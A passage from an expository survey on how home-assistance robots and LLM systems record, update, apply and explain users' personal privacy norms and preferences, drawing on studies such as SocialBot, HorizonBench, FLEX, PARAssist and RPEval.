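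If Karli gives a broad permission after a narrower prohibition about her husband, a rule based on breadth and order can't tell whether she forgot the prohibition or forgave him, because she would say the same words in the same order either way. The robot can detect such cases automatically by checking whether a new permission covers something she prohibited earlier. It should then ask her, for example, "In March you asked me not to tell your husband about your prescriptions. Should I still keep them from him?" Until she answers, it should follow the old prohibition. If the broad permission came first, the robot doesn't need to ask, because the later prohibition is clearly an exception.

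The agent should ask a question in the second example too. Karli may have forbidden sharing after reading about a data leak, without thinking of her children. If the agent stayed silent, it would protect her privacy but keep her children from learning something she had insisted they should know.

The result can also depend on how a programmer writes the frame, because the exceptions depend on how much each behaviour covers, not on which context is narrower. Suppose Pieter says, "Don't mention my pills when Joan's sister is here", and later, "You may mention my pills when I have company." If both frames put the guests in the context, the behaviours are identical and the later permission takes precedence, even in front of Joan's sister. If the frames put the guests in the behaviour, as the people who hear about the pills, the earlier prohibition is narrower and takes precedence. Pieter's words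 are the same in both cases, so the robot has another reason to ask him.

### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues tested their rules in SocialBot, a program that people talk to through the workplace chat service Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what they like or dislike among foods, drinks and academic subjects, and whom it may tell. When someone asks about another user's tastes, SocialBot answers only if it can infer that the other user permits this. Otherwise it replies that it can't say, and if it has no preference on record, it replies that it doesn't know. (The two replies differ, so a refusal can itself reveal that somebody has told SocialBot something. This matters little for soda, but it would matter for Pieter's illness.)

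The researchers wrote 1,536 artificial dialogues to cover the possible conflicts, each with two preferences, two norms and one question. SocialBot gave the correct reply every time. Olson and colleagues compare this with choosing at random among five replies, which is easy to beat. The perfect score is more informative because it shows that the program translated every sentence well enough to get the intended answer and applied the rules as designed.

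The test can't show whether conclusions drawn from the rules match what people mean. In one dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer, according to the researchers' label, is that SocialBot can't say. But Plato could easily have meant that juice was an exception for Socrates too. Finding out how often people mean this would require asking them. The researchers are collecting conversations with real users, but expect this to take some time.

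The test also covered only one type of action, sharing preferences, and used a narrow range of sentences. The program needs background knowledge, such as that juice is a drink, to detect that two norms conflict. It also handles only one person's norms at a time, so it can't decide what to do when Joan and Pieter disagree.

### Changes that nobody states

SocialBot's users always stated their new rule. In a real home, Pieter might mention that he has told all his friends about his illness without thinking to add that the robot may now announce his pills. A robot that used an LLM to update his record would have to infer that his old rule might no longer be needed.

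*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs notice such changes in preferences. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now.

The researchers had LLMs generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. The generating program set when a life event would change a preference. The user then mentioned the event without stating the new preference, though later conversations sometimes expressed it. The benchmark has 4,245 questions with five possible replies each, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. For these, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference, so the researchers could count how often models chose it.

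In the main test of 25 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right, and ten models did worse than random guessing. All 25 chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong replies, but the difference was modest, at an average of 29% of errors against an expected 25%. Models also did badly when the preference had stayed the same, averaging 27.9% right, compared with 25.1% when it had changed. Most of their difficulty therefore came from something other than the change. The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

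A smaller test used 200 questions about changed preferences and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers gave each model either the whole history or only the relevant conversations. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. In a fourth, the model wrote notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preferences, and then answered from its notes. The table gives percentages of all answers:

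| What the model saw | Astra: correct | Astra: outdated | Argon: correct | Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| Same, with the change stated | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |
| The model's own notes | 21.5 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 31.5 |

With the whole history, Astra chose the outdated reply slightly more often than the correct one. Argon did much better, but more than half of its errors were outdated replies. Removing the irrelevant conversations helped neither model, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Stating the change helped both, which supports asking the user directly. Even then, Astra got only about half the questions right, so a robot's LLM may not apply a preference even when the user has stated it.

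The poor results from notes are the most worrying for a robot that turns conversations into rules. A model writing notes doesn't know what it will be asked later, so it may leave out an event that turns out to matter. Searching the history can also miss the relevant event. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it received only the ten turns that best matched the question. The conversation about becoming a chief executive doesn't mention discussion styles, so a search for discussion styles misses it. Likewise, a robot that searches for "interruptions" before dinner may miss the news that Pieter's friends now know about his illness.

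People seem able to make these inferences when they are shown the relevant preference and life event. For 60 questions, three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority chose the intended new preference 87% of the time. The models had more to work out, because they also had to identify which preference to consider and which event might have changed it.

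A robot also has to consider that most events change little. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after something new they had planned. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The participants were nearly all under 40 and mostly worked in data annotation or AI training, so the figure may differ for people like Joan and Pieter, and it doesn't measure how often personal norms change. But if large changes are this uncommon, the robot shouldn't rewrite Pieter's rule because of one piece of news. It should ask, "Now that your friends know, may I mention your pills when they're here?"

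HorizonBench and SocialBot test different abilities, so their scores aren't comparable. SocialBot received each change as a written sentence and had to apply known rules to it. The models in HorizonBench had to infer the change, and the questions were about conversation preferences, not prohibitions for a robot to obey.

### Inspecting, correcting and erasing the record

A robot can misread a person or miss a change, so Pieter needs to be able to see what it has recorded. He may not know that a particular entry exists. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that only 4.64% of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory followed a direct command from the user. The system extracted the rest from conversation automatically. Entries can also go beyond plain facts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) cites one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A robot could similarly turn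 Pieter's rule into a note that he is ashamed of his illness, and he should be able to remove that note.

How the robot presents the record affects how well and how quickly people understand it. In another study in the dissertation, Chen had people read about someone else's reasons for missing health goals, either as the original conversation, as a structured list or in an interactive diagram. With the longer conversations, readers of the original got 98% of the basic questions right, compared with 90% for the list and 94% for the diagram. But they took 70 seconds on average to answer correctly, compared with 44 for the list and 60 for the diagram. Of the people who had used the list, 62.5% said they would have preferred the conversation, often because it gave more context.

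Pieter would be reading about himself, so he may need less context than these readers did, but a short list of rules, each supported by his own words, would let him read quickly and still get the detail. If he prefers to listen, the robot can read out the rules on one subject at a time, when nobody else is in the room. The robot should also mark which rules he stated and which it inferred.

When Pieter corrects a rule, the robot should tell him what will change before it saves the new version. "So I may now mention your pills to the nurse, but not to Joan's sister" is easier to check than a list of logical conditions. Pieter may also want to limit how the robot uses a fact without deleting it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends this for companion programs. For example, a user could confine something they said about a problem at work to conversations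 about that problem. Pieter could let the robot use his diagnosis to time reminders but not to suggest conversation topics.

Erasing a rule has less obvious effects. If Pieter deletes his rule against mentioning pills, he hasn't given permission to mention them, so the robot should return to its default norm, which is also to stay quiet. Deletion can also bring an older rule back into force. In the second Karli example, if she deletes "Do not share my medical records", her earlier statement about her children again allows the agent to tell them about her health. She may want this, or she may have forgotten the earlier statement. The robot should therefore distinguish between "forget that I said this" and "this no longer applies", and tell the person about any older rule that would return.

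When the robot deletes a rule, it also has to delete the passages the rule came from and anything it inferred from the rule. Otherwise, a program that reviews recent conversations in a system like CarryOn could find the deleted fact and record it again. The robot may keep a note that Pieter deleted something, to avoid recording it again, but the note shouldn't include the deleted content.

The opposite danger is that the robot forgets a rule on its own. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a robot memory that discards details its users are unlikely to need, and changes its criteria when they complain that it forgot something. This cut the size of the memory by 45% without making the robot's answers less accurate. The method suits questions such as where somebody left the keys. But Pieter may need his rule only a few times a year, and if the robot discarded it, he would find out only when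 the robot told a guest about his pills. A robot should keep personal norms until the person removes them. If a norm seems to have fallen out of use, the robot can ask whether it still applies.

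## Turning recorded norms into robot behaviour

It is eight in the evening, Pieter has a friend over for dinner, and his pills are due. To follow the rules he has given it, the robot has to recognise that the friend counts as company, work out which of its possible actions would count as interrupting, and choose among the others. It also has to decide details that the rule leaves open, such as how loud the chime should be and how close to come to the table. The robot can break Pieter's rule by making a mistake at any of these steps, even if it has recorded the rule perfectly.

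### Recognising when a rule applies

SONAR, the control system from Delft, recognised situations by applying fuzzy rules to its sensor data. A newer approach is to give camera images to a multimodal LLM, which accepts pictures as well as text. Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) tried this in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* with a TurtleBot 4, a research robot built on the chassis of a robot vacuum cleaner. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide when the robot should vacuum, which it simulated by driving around.

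The robot first turns on the spot, taking ten pictures of half the room, one per second. GPT-4o lists the people, pets and activities in the pictures. It then reasons in writing about the household's values, the time of day and the consequences of each option, and decides whether the robot should clean, keep watching or return to its dock. The robot keeps taking pictures while it cleans so it can stop if the situation changes.

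In a living room, GPT-4o recognised that someone on the sofa was watching television and put off cleaning because of the noise. When the same person was looking at a phone, it decided this didn't require silence and started to clean. It also put off cleaning when a dog was moving around nearby, because the robot might hurt or frighten the dog.

These decisions seem sensible, but Abbo and colleagues observed the robot without measuring how often it was right. GPT-4o was also instructed to respect the homeowner's values without being given them, so it had to guess what people wanted. Someone reading bad news on a phone, for example, might want silence more than someone watching television. The researchers suggest adding users' stated habits and preferences to the instructions.

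With a recorded rule, the model would only have to decide whether anyone besides Joan and Pieter is at the table, instead of whether an interruption is appropriate. That is an easier task, and a designer can measure how often the model gets it right. The pictures would still leave the home unless the model ran locally, which Abbo and colleagues hope to try.

A robot can misread a single picture, so some systems wait for several observations to agree. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that records a user's location only if three of its last five guesses match, and otherwise records it as unknown. It guesses the user's activity every 25 seconds and applies a stricter test, so a new activity can take about two minutes to register. That delay is acceptable for learning someone's habits, but during it the robot could mention Pieter's pills in front of a guest. The robot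 should apply a prohibition like this one as soon as it might have seen a guest, and require several clear views before it concludes that the guest has left.

### Checks and rankings

Once the robot knows Pieter's rule applies, it has to compare the rule with what it plans to do. SocialBot could do this with logic because it had only one type of action, sharing a preference. A home robot has more ways to break a rule. It could avoid saying "pills" but carry the pill box to the table, from which the guest would learn just as much. The robot therefore has to check what an action would reveal and to whom, as well as its name.

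A norm should work as a check, which removes plans that break it. A preference should work as a ranking, which orders the plans that remain. If *A* is the set of possible plans, the robot chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{ok}}} U(a), \qquad A_{\text{ok}} = \{a \in A : a \text{ breaks no active norm}\}$$

where *U* measures how well a plan fits the person's preferences. Suppose the robot can remind someone by speaking, sounding a chime or waiting until the guest leaves. For Pieter, the check removes speech, and the chime wins because he prefers it to a late reminder. Joan has no rule against speech, so all three options remain and speech wins.

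Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built both ideas into one planner. They imagine a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, with enough money for only one of them. It has a rule to bring back everything the person wants and a rule against leaving with anything it hasn't paid for. The planner counts how many times a plan τ would break each rule *r*, written *V*ᵣ(τ). Every rule has a priority level and a weight *w*ᵣ, and the cost of a plan at level *z* is

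$$C_z(\tau) = \sum_{r \,:\, \text{priority}(r) = z} w_r V_r(\tau)$$

The planner compares plans at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. Three of the robot's plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Items stolen | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Since the rule against stealing has the higher priority, the planner rejects the second plan and then ranks the first above the third. If both rules had the same priority, the planner would compare the plans by weight. With a weight of 2 for stealing an item and 3 for leaving one behind, the robot would steal the glasses, because stealing would carry a penalty of 2 and honest shopping a penalty of 3.

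The same thing could happen to Pieter. If an interruption scores −5 and each message delivered on time scores 1, the robot will interrupt his dinner once six messages have arrived. If not interrupting dinner has a higher priority level than delivering messages on time, the robot will not interrupt him however many arrive.

Priority levels also help when every plan breaks some rule. A strict check would reject every plan and leave the robot with nothing to do, while Kasenberg and colleagues' planner picks the plan that least violates the highest-priority rules. A designer could put safety at the top, personal norms below it and preferences at the bottom. The robot would then shout about a kitchen fire no matter who was at the table, but stay quiet about an ordinary phone message.

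### From feedback to speed and distance

Many of a person's wishes concern how the robot does something rather than whether it does it. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, developed a way to turn spoken or written feedback into such settings for people with paralysis, who may find it exhausting to answer long series of questions. Their system adjusts how fast the robot moves, how often it announces what it is doing and how far it stays from the user. It works in three steps:

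1. An LLM reads the person's background and feedback and relates them to a framework that occupational therapists use to describe patients' needs. For each phase of a task, it writes a default setting, any exceptions and the reasons for them. For example, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a large one when it approaches from the side, because the person finds that uncomfortable.
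2. The LLM turns these statements into a decision tree for each setting. The robot answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is approaching the user's side, until it reaches a value.
3. The system does all this ten times. A different LLM checks the trees for structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere, and picks the best set. If none of the ten is free of faults, the system asks a human to review them.

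Decision trees suit a robot because they always give the same setting for the same answers, and a person can read them. However, they can express only the settings that the designer provided. If someone says, "Never come up on my left side," this system could set a larger distance or a slower approach on that side, but it could not forbid the approach.

Ten adults with paralysis (average age 45) watched videos of a robot fetching and placing objects in a kitchen, then gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free feedback took 6 minutes 16 seconds. In the third method, participants chose between pairs of settings. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but they had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

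Participants also rated each method on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload scale. Free feedback scored better than pairwise comparison on every measure, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. It scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the last two results to one participant who was already exhausted from the pairwise comparisons.

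The study gives good reason not to make people compare every pair, but it doesn't show that free feedback works better than a short questionnaire. The researchers also didn't test methods that choose only the most informative pairs, though they believe these would still be too tiring. The best argument for free feedback is that people can mention things no questionnaire asked about. Participants' comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

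The translation into trees seems to have worked. Two experts traced all 42 of the LLM's statements about participants' preferences and found that the trees represented each one correctly. Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the settings safe and faithful to the feedback. But nobody ran the finished trees on a robot, and a person had remotely controlled the robot's arm in the videos, so participants approved a description of behaviour they hadn't seen.

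### Learning from corrections

People may notice what they want only when the robot gets it wrong. Sharma and Sundaralingam worked on an earlier method that let people correct a robot's motion in ordinary language. On tasks where the original planner had failed, the method succeeded 81% of the time after one correction and 93% after two.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, introduces a system called FLEX that also tries to learn what a correction implies for later tasks. FLEX scores a movement τ by adding up its features at each moment, such as the distance to a laptop:

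$$R(\tau) = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \theta^{\top}\Phi(s^i)$$

Φ lists the features of each state *s*, and θ says how much each one matters. FLEX learns the list from language and the weights from demonstrations of good movements. Suppose it is carrying coffee and the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" An LLM can then make three kinds of edit:

- ADD puts distance from the laptop on the list.
- GENERALIZE widens this to distance from all electronics.
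- MASK removes features that don't matter for the task, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The researchers first tested FLEX on a simulated grid, with seven scenarios that each required different edits. They compared it with a method that only adds features, one that starts with every feature and masks some, and a single LLM prompt that rewrites the list in one go. A score of 1 means the best possible movement and 0 the worst:

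| Edits required | FLEX | Add only | Mask only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so methods with only one of them predictably did worse. The comparison with the single prompt is more informative because that method could make any edit, yet it was much less reliable than FLEX.

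They then asked 12 people to correct a simulated robot arm by typing. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both rival methods for understanding what they meant, and higher than the add-only method for performing the task. FLEX's lead in ease of use wasn't significant. However, the researchers told participants which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The study shows that people can convey a sensible preference to FLEX, but it didn't test whether FLEX can learn a person's own preferences.

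That is a serious gap, because FLEX relies on the LLM's common sense, which the FLEX paper acknowledges can fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Most people who protect a laptop from coffee would protect a phone too. But if Pieter says, "Don't mention my pills to Joan's sister," he may mean all visitors, all of Joan's family or only the sister. The LLM would pick the most common interpretation, and Pieter's rules matter most where he differs from other people. GENERALIZE would be safer if the robot used it to suggest a question rather than to change his rule.

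FLEX also doesn't use the degree expressed in a correction, so it can't learn how much distance matters from "stay even further away". Everything it learns is a weight in a sum, so it is suitable for ranking plans but not for checking them. If a designer stored Pieter's rule as one of these features, MASK might delete it after an unrelated correction about coffee.

### When the request is vague

Sometimes the robot has to work out what the person wants it to do before it can consider how to do it. "Help me with the laundry" could mean fetching the detergent, emptying the dryer or picking up a sock. Aliasghari and Nejat designed PARAssist to interpret such requests by learning which kinds of task a person tends to hand over.

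The robot watches what the user does alone and notes what they ask it to do. An LLM rates each task on 15 demands, including strength, bending down, reaching overhead and memory. From these ratings, a simple statistical model learns to estimate how likely the user is to want help with a new task. When a vague request comes, the LLM suggests possible tasks and scores how relevant each one is to the situation. PARAssist then calculates

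$$\text{overall score} = \text{relevance} \times \text{preference}$$

For instance, emptying the dryer might have a relevance of 0.9 and a preference score of 0.4, which multiply to 0.36. Picking up a sock might have a relevance of 0.6 and a preference score of 0.9, which multiply to 0.54, so the robot would offer to pick up the sock. The user makes the final choice.

In the main test, PARAssist processed videos of a user who had asked for help with reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things, depending on the scenario. The user then started the washing machine and asked for help with the laundry. Each scenario had ten trials. At least one of PARAssist's top two suggestions both fitted the pattern of earlier requests and helped with the laundry in 9 trials for reaching, 10 for bending and 10 for lifting. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 trials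 for reaching and 6 for lifting.

The suggestions took about a minute to produce. Reducing the LLMs' reasoning cut this to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the number of good trials fell to 8, 10 and 7. Someone sorting laundry might accept a one-minute delay, but a robot that takes that long to decide whether it may speak at dinner is of little use. This is a reason to check norms with quick explicit rules and keep the LLM's slower reasoning for open requests.

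Aliasghari and Nejat haven't yet tested PARAssist with users. The patterns in their scenarios were also unusually clear, since the user always asked for help with one kind of demand and never with another. Real people have reasons that a list of demands can't capture. Pieter, for example, may let the robot carry heavy shopping but not his equally heavy box of letters.

None of these four robot systems checks its plans against prohibitions that a particular person has stated. The vacuum robot comes closest, because it checks whether cleaning would violate somebody's values, but it has to guess those values.

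### When to leave a preference unused

A robot that remembers what Joan likes can also bring it up too often. Suppose it knows that she loves spicy food. If she asks for her usual kind of dinner, the robot should suggest something spicy. If she asks for ideas for the week, some of the suggestions should be spicy. If she asks what to cook for Pieter, who has an upset stomach, the robot should ignore her preference.

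Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a benchmark called RPEval around these three cases, which they label "Dominate", "Support" and "Ignore". An LLM generated everyday requests and then invented preferences to fit each label. For example, one user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. People checked a sample of the 8,255 pairs, which left a test set of 953. The models had to choose the right label, and their instructions told them to consider whether the preference applied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each label:

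| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

The models applied irrelevant preferences between 62% and 94% of the time, and three of the four did worse on these cases than random guessing. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so at most 6% of the time.

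Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their figures don't clearly support this, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. Newer models may also do better than these four.

The researchers' remedy is to have the LLM consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. If *q* is the request, *m* the remembered preferences and *i* a possible intention, then

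$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

Joan probably wouldn't have mentioned Pieter's stomach if she wanted a hot curry, so the first term is low for that intention. The LLM can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so it ranks the intentions on each term and picks the one with the best combined rank. With this method, 24% of responses used every preference correctly, compared with 7% for the best alternative prompt. On past failures of a commercial assistant, the method reached 73%, compared with 48% for ordinary prompting.

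RPEval's users are fictional, but there is similar evidence from real users. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When it was told to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected queries for which memory changed the answer a lot, so the effect on everyday queries is probably smaller. People's choices were also somewhat unstable, as ten participants who repeated some comparisons three days later favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

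Other people can hear a robot, so it has an extra reason to be careful about what it says. If it recommends a film to Joan's guests "because Joan has trouble sleeping", it reveals something about her health.

The robot should check every norm whose conditions hold, whatever the request, and give the LLM only the preferences relevant to that request. An LLM may reasonably leave out a preference that seems unrelated, but it shouldn't decide whether to consider Pieter's rule. If a guest asks the robot what it is doing this evening, the question isn't about medicine, yet an honest answer might mention Pieter's eight o'clock pills.

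### Stating the rule behind an action

When the robot gets something wrong, Pieter can correct it more easily if he knows which rule it was following. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of how this could work, a shopping robot that could discuss its rules in ordinary English.

A user can ask which rules the robot follows, what it did and which rules it broke. For example, if the robot buys the glasses but leaves the watch behind, it reports that it broke the rule to bring back everything. If the user asks why, the robot works out a plan in which it brings back both items. It then explains that this plan would have meant taking the glasses without paying, which is worse than leaving the watch behind.

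The user can then change the rules. "You must not" adds a prohibition and "you may" removes one. The user can also try out a change first by starting a sentence with "suppose". If the user supposes that the robot didn't have to bring everything back, it replies that it would simply have left the store. The user can then say "make it so" to adopt the change. Pieter could use this to find out how an exception for old friends would affect the robot's behaviour before he agrees to it.

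Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations, but not the corrections, with 89 people who read transcripts online. Some read the full explanations, some read vague ones (such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules), and others read word-for-word translations of the robot's logic. People who read the full explanations found the robot easier to understand and said they had a better grasp of how it makes decisions. They also had more trust that it would follow norms than people who read the literal translations, but not significantly more than people who read the vague explanations.

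These explanations come from the same rules and calculations that chose the action. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) argues that a robot's explanations should track its actual decision-making in this way. The vacuum robot also gives a short explanation, but GPT-4o writes it by summarising its own reasoning. The summary may not give the real reason for the decision, so correcting the stated reason may not change the robot's behaviour.

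The robot can break Pieter's rule by explaining its behaviour in front of his friends, just as it can by asking a question. At the table, it could say only that it is following one of his instructions, and give the details after the guest has gone.

The 2019 system has limits that would matter in a home. It handles only simple rules, and to remove one, the user has to state it exactly. It also gives each new rule priority over all earlier ones. If Pieter said on Tuesday, "You must read me my messages when they arrive," the robot would read them out at Friday's dinner despite his older rule about company. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest the robot could instead show what it would do if the new rule had a higher or lower priority, and ask which the user wants. They also point out that the system doesn't restrict who may change its rules, so a curious guest could tell the robot that it may talk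 about Pieter's pills and then ask about them.

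## Wrong inferences from short conversations

A robot that follows its rules can still behave badly if one of them is wrong. After a few short conversations, most of what it has recorded about Pieter is based on one or two sentences. It has to guess the rest, such as how broadly he meant a rule to apply and whether he will still want it tomorrow.

A repair that works for one kind of wrong guess can fail for another. If the robot misheard Pieter, it can read the rule back to him. But if he was only in a bad mood, he may confirm the rule that evening and regret it the next day. Five errors are worth telling apart:

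| Error | Cause | Visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard or misunderstood speech | Noise, an accent, or a question the person took differently | The recorded words make little sense, or the person keeps repeating themselves | Restate the rule and invite a correction |
| Scope too wide or too narrow | The person's words or examples fit several rules | The robot's behaviour surprises the person in a new situation | Ask about a case on which the possible rules disagree |
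| A passing mood taken for a standing norm | Tiredness, pain or a bad day | All the evidence comes from one occasion | Ask again on another day |
| An answer given to please | Politeness, or a wish to end the conversation | The person agrees even with opposite suggestions | Offer alternatives without favouring one |
| A gap filled from a stereotype | An LLM's associations with an age, culture or gender | Nothing the person said supports the entry | Delete the entry and ask |

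### Misunderstandings in a spoken interview

People with visual impairments differ a lot in how they get around. For example, some cross a street only at traffic lights, and others never cross where there are trams. In *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) tested whether a talking computer program could build a user model of these habits by asking about them.

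The user model was a tree with an activity at the top, such as going to work. The next level held ways of doing the activity, such as taking the bus, and the level below that held their parts, such as getting a ticket. The program also asked which values an activity helped or harmed, and where the person needed assistance.

In the first study, seven Czech speakers talked to the program for up to 45 minutes. A researcher typed in exactly what they said, so the program couldn't mishear them. The conversations still went wrong because people misunderstood the questions. They lost their place in the tree and confused ways of doing something with parts of it. They had particular trouble with the word "value". When the program asked which values swimming promoted, one person named the presence of a friend, probably meaning that a friend's company made swimming more attractive. Other people named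 something bad, such as fear, as a value, so "negatively influenced" described an improvement.

For the second study, the researchers simplified the questions and gave participants a tutorial. The program asked about "routes" to a doctor and a restaurant, and offered seven values, including safety, comfort and independence. Eight people took part, this time in English and with automatic speech recognition. They were less confused about the tree, and the mean usability score rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is still below average. We can't tell which change helped, because the researchers changed the language, the questions and the speech recognition together.

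Speech recognition caused new errors. The program transcribed "on foot" as "on food" and "by foot" as "buy food". It repeated its interpretation and asked whether it was right, but some people said yes anyway because they hadn't noticed the mistake or didn't want to bother correcting it. Berka and colleagues name two participants, out of eight, whose user models ended up with false information this way. The list of values prevented a similar error when the program transcribed "health" as "house" three times in a row. "House" wasn't on the list, so the program couldn't store it and the record stayed correct, though the person was frustrated.

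Berka and colleagues found that one misunderstanding often led to another. People who didn't understand the structure of the tree misunderstood the terms, then didn't know how to answer, and finally gave answers that the program couldn't interpret. This is a good reason for a robot not to question people using the terms in its own record. If Pieter misunderstands a question about the "scope" of his "norm", better speech recognition won't help. The robot should instead ask him which of his friends may hear about his pills.

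The paper doesn't report what share of the entries was wrong. The dataset *Additional files belonging to the paper* (Berka, Balata and colleagues, 2020) contains participants' comments and the resulting user models, so others could check them for errors. The samples were small, and nobody in the second study was a native English speaker. Newer speech recognition may make fewer errors, but people could still confirm those that remain.

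### Answers given to please

Some people confirm a robot's mistaken guess because correcting it is a nuisance. Others may agree to be polite or because the robot seems sure of itself. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) cites an experiment in which people changed their initial answers to match those of a group of robots. A single robot may exert less pressure, but its wording can still make agreement easy. If it asks Pieter, "You'd like me to keep quiet when Joan's sister is here, wouldn't you?", his "yes" is evidence that he wants this only to the extent that he would have said "no" if he didn't.

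A more neutral question would be, "When Joan's sister is here, should I speak up or wait until she has gone?" The robot could also ask a week later whether it may speak. If Pieter agrees to that as well, he may have changed his mind, or he may just be agreeing with whatever the robot suggests. The robot should then ask him to say in his own words what he wants.

### Five refusals in one evening

Even a sincere answer that the robot hears correctly may hold only for that day. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to Joan disliking reminders in general. If she does, she refuses each reminder with probability 0.9, and if she doesn't, she refuses half of them because she is busy or has already done the task. One evening the robot offers five reminders and Joan refuses them all.

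Using Bayes' rule, the robot can multiply the odds that Joan dislikes reminders by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for each separate refusal. After *n* separate refusals, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{dislikes})}{P(\text{doesn't})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 1.8^{\,n}$$

If the robot treats the five refusals as independent, the odds rise to 4.7 and the probability to 0.83. But suppose Joan had a toothache and would have refused anything that evening. Once she has refused the first reminder because of the toothache, the other four refusals are certain whatever she thinks of reminders in general, so the five count as one and the probability is only 0.31.

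| Separate refusals | Probability that Joan dislikes reminders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.83 |

The robot usually won't know about the toothache. Refusals on one evening may also be only partly connected, and then the right answer lies between 0.31 and 0.83. Counting all the refusals from one evening as one is cautious, and the robot can relax this rule if Joan gives a different reason each time. The robot must also avoid counting its own notes as evidence. If an LLM writes "Joan dislikes reminders" after the toothache and rereads it a week later, it has learned nothing new about her.

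The robot would learn more from an acceptance on another day than from another refusal. Joan accepts a reminder with probability 0.1 if she dislikes reminders and 0.5 if she doesn't, so one acceptance divides the odds that she dislikes them by five. Even after five independent refusals, an acceptance would lower the probability that she dislikes them from 0.83 to 0.49.

If Joan says, "No more reminders tonight," the robot should stop regardless of this estimate, subject to any exception they have agreed for her medicine. It should use the estimate only to decide what to do tomorrow.

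### When a few examples are enough

Despite these errors, research on tidying shows that a robot can sometimes learn a person's preferences from a handful of examples rather than months of data. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that learns where a person keeps things. The user might say that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. An LLM summarises these examples as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and uses it to place new objects.

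The researchers wrote 96 scenarios, each with four to ten examples and the same number of new objects. They compared the method with several alternatives:

| Method | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| LLM with no examples | 45.6% |
| LLM with examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Matching each object to the most similar example | 83.7% |
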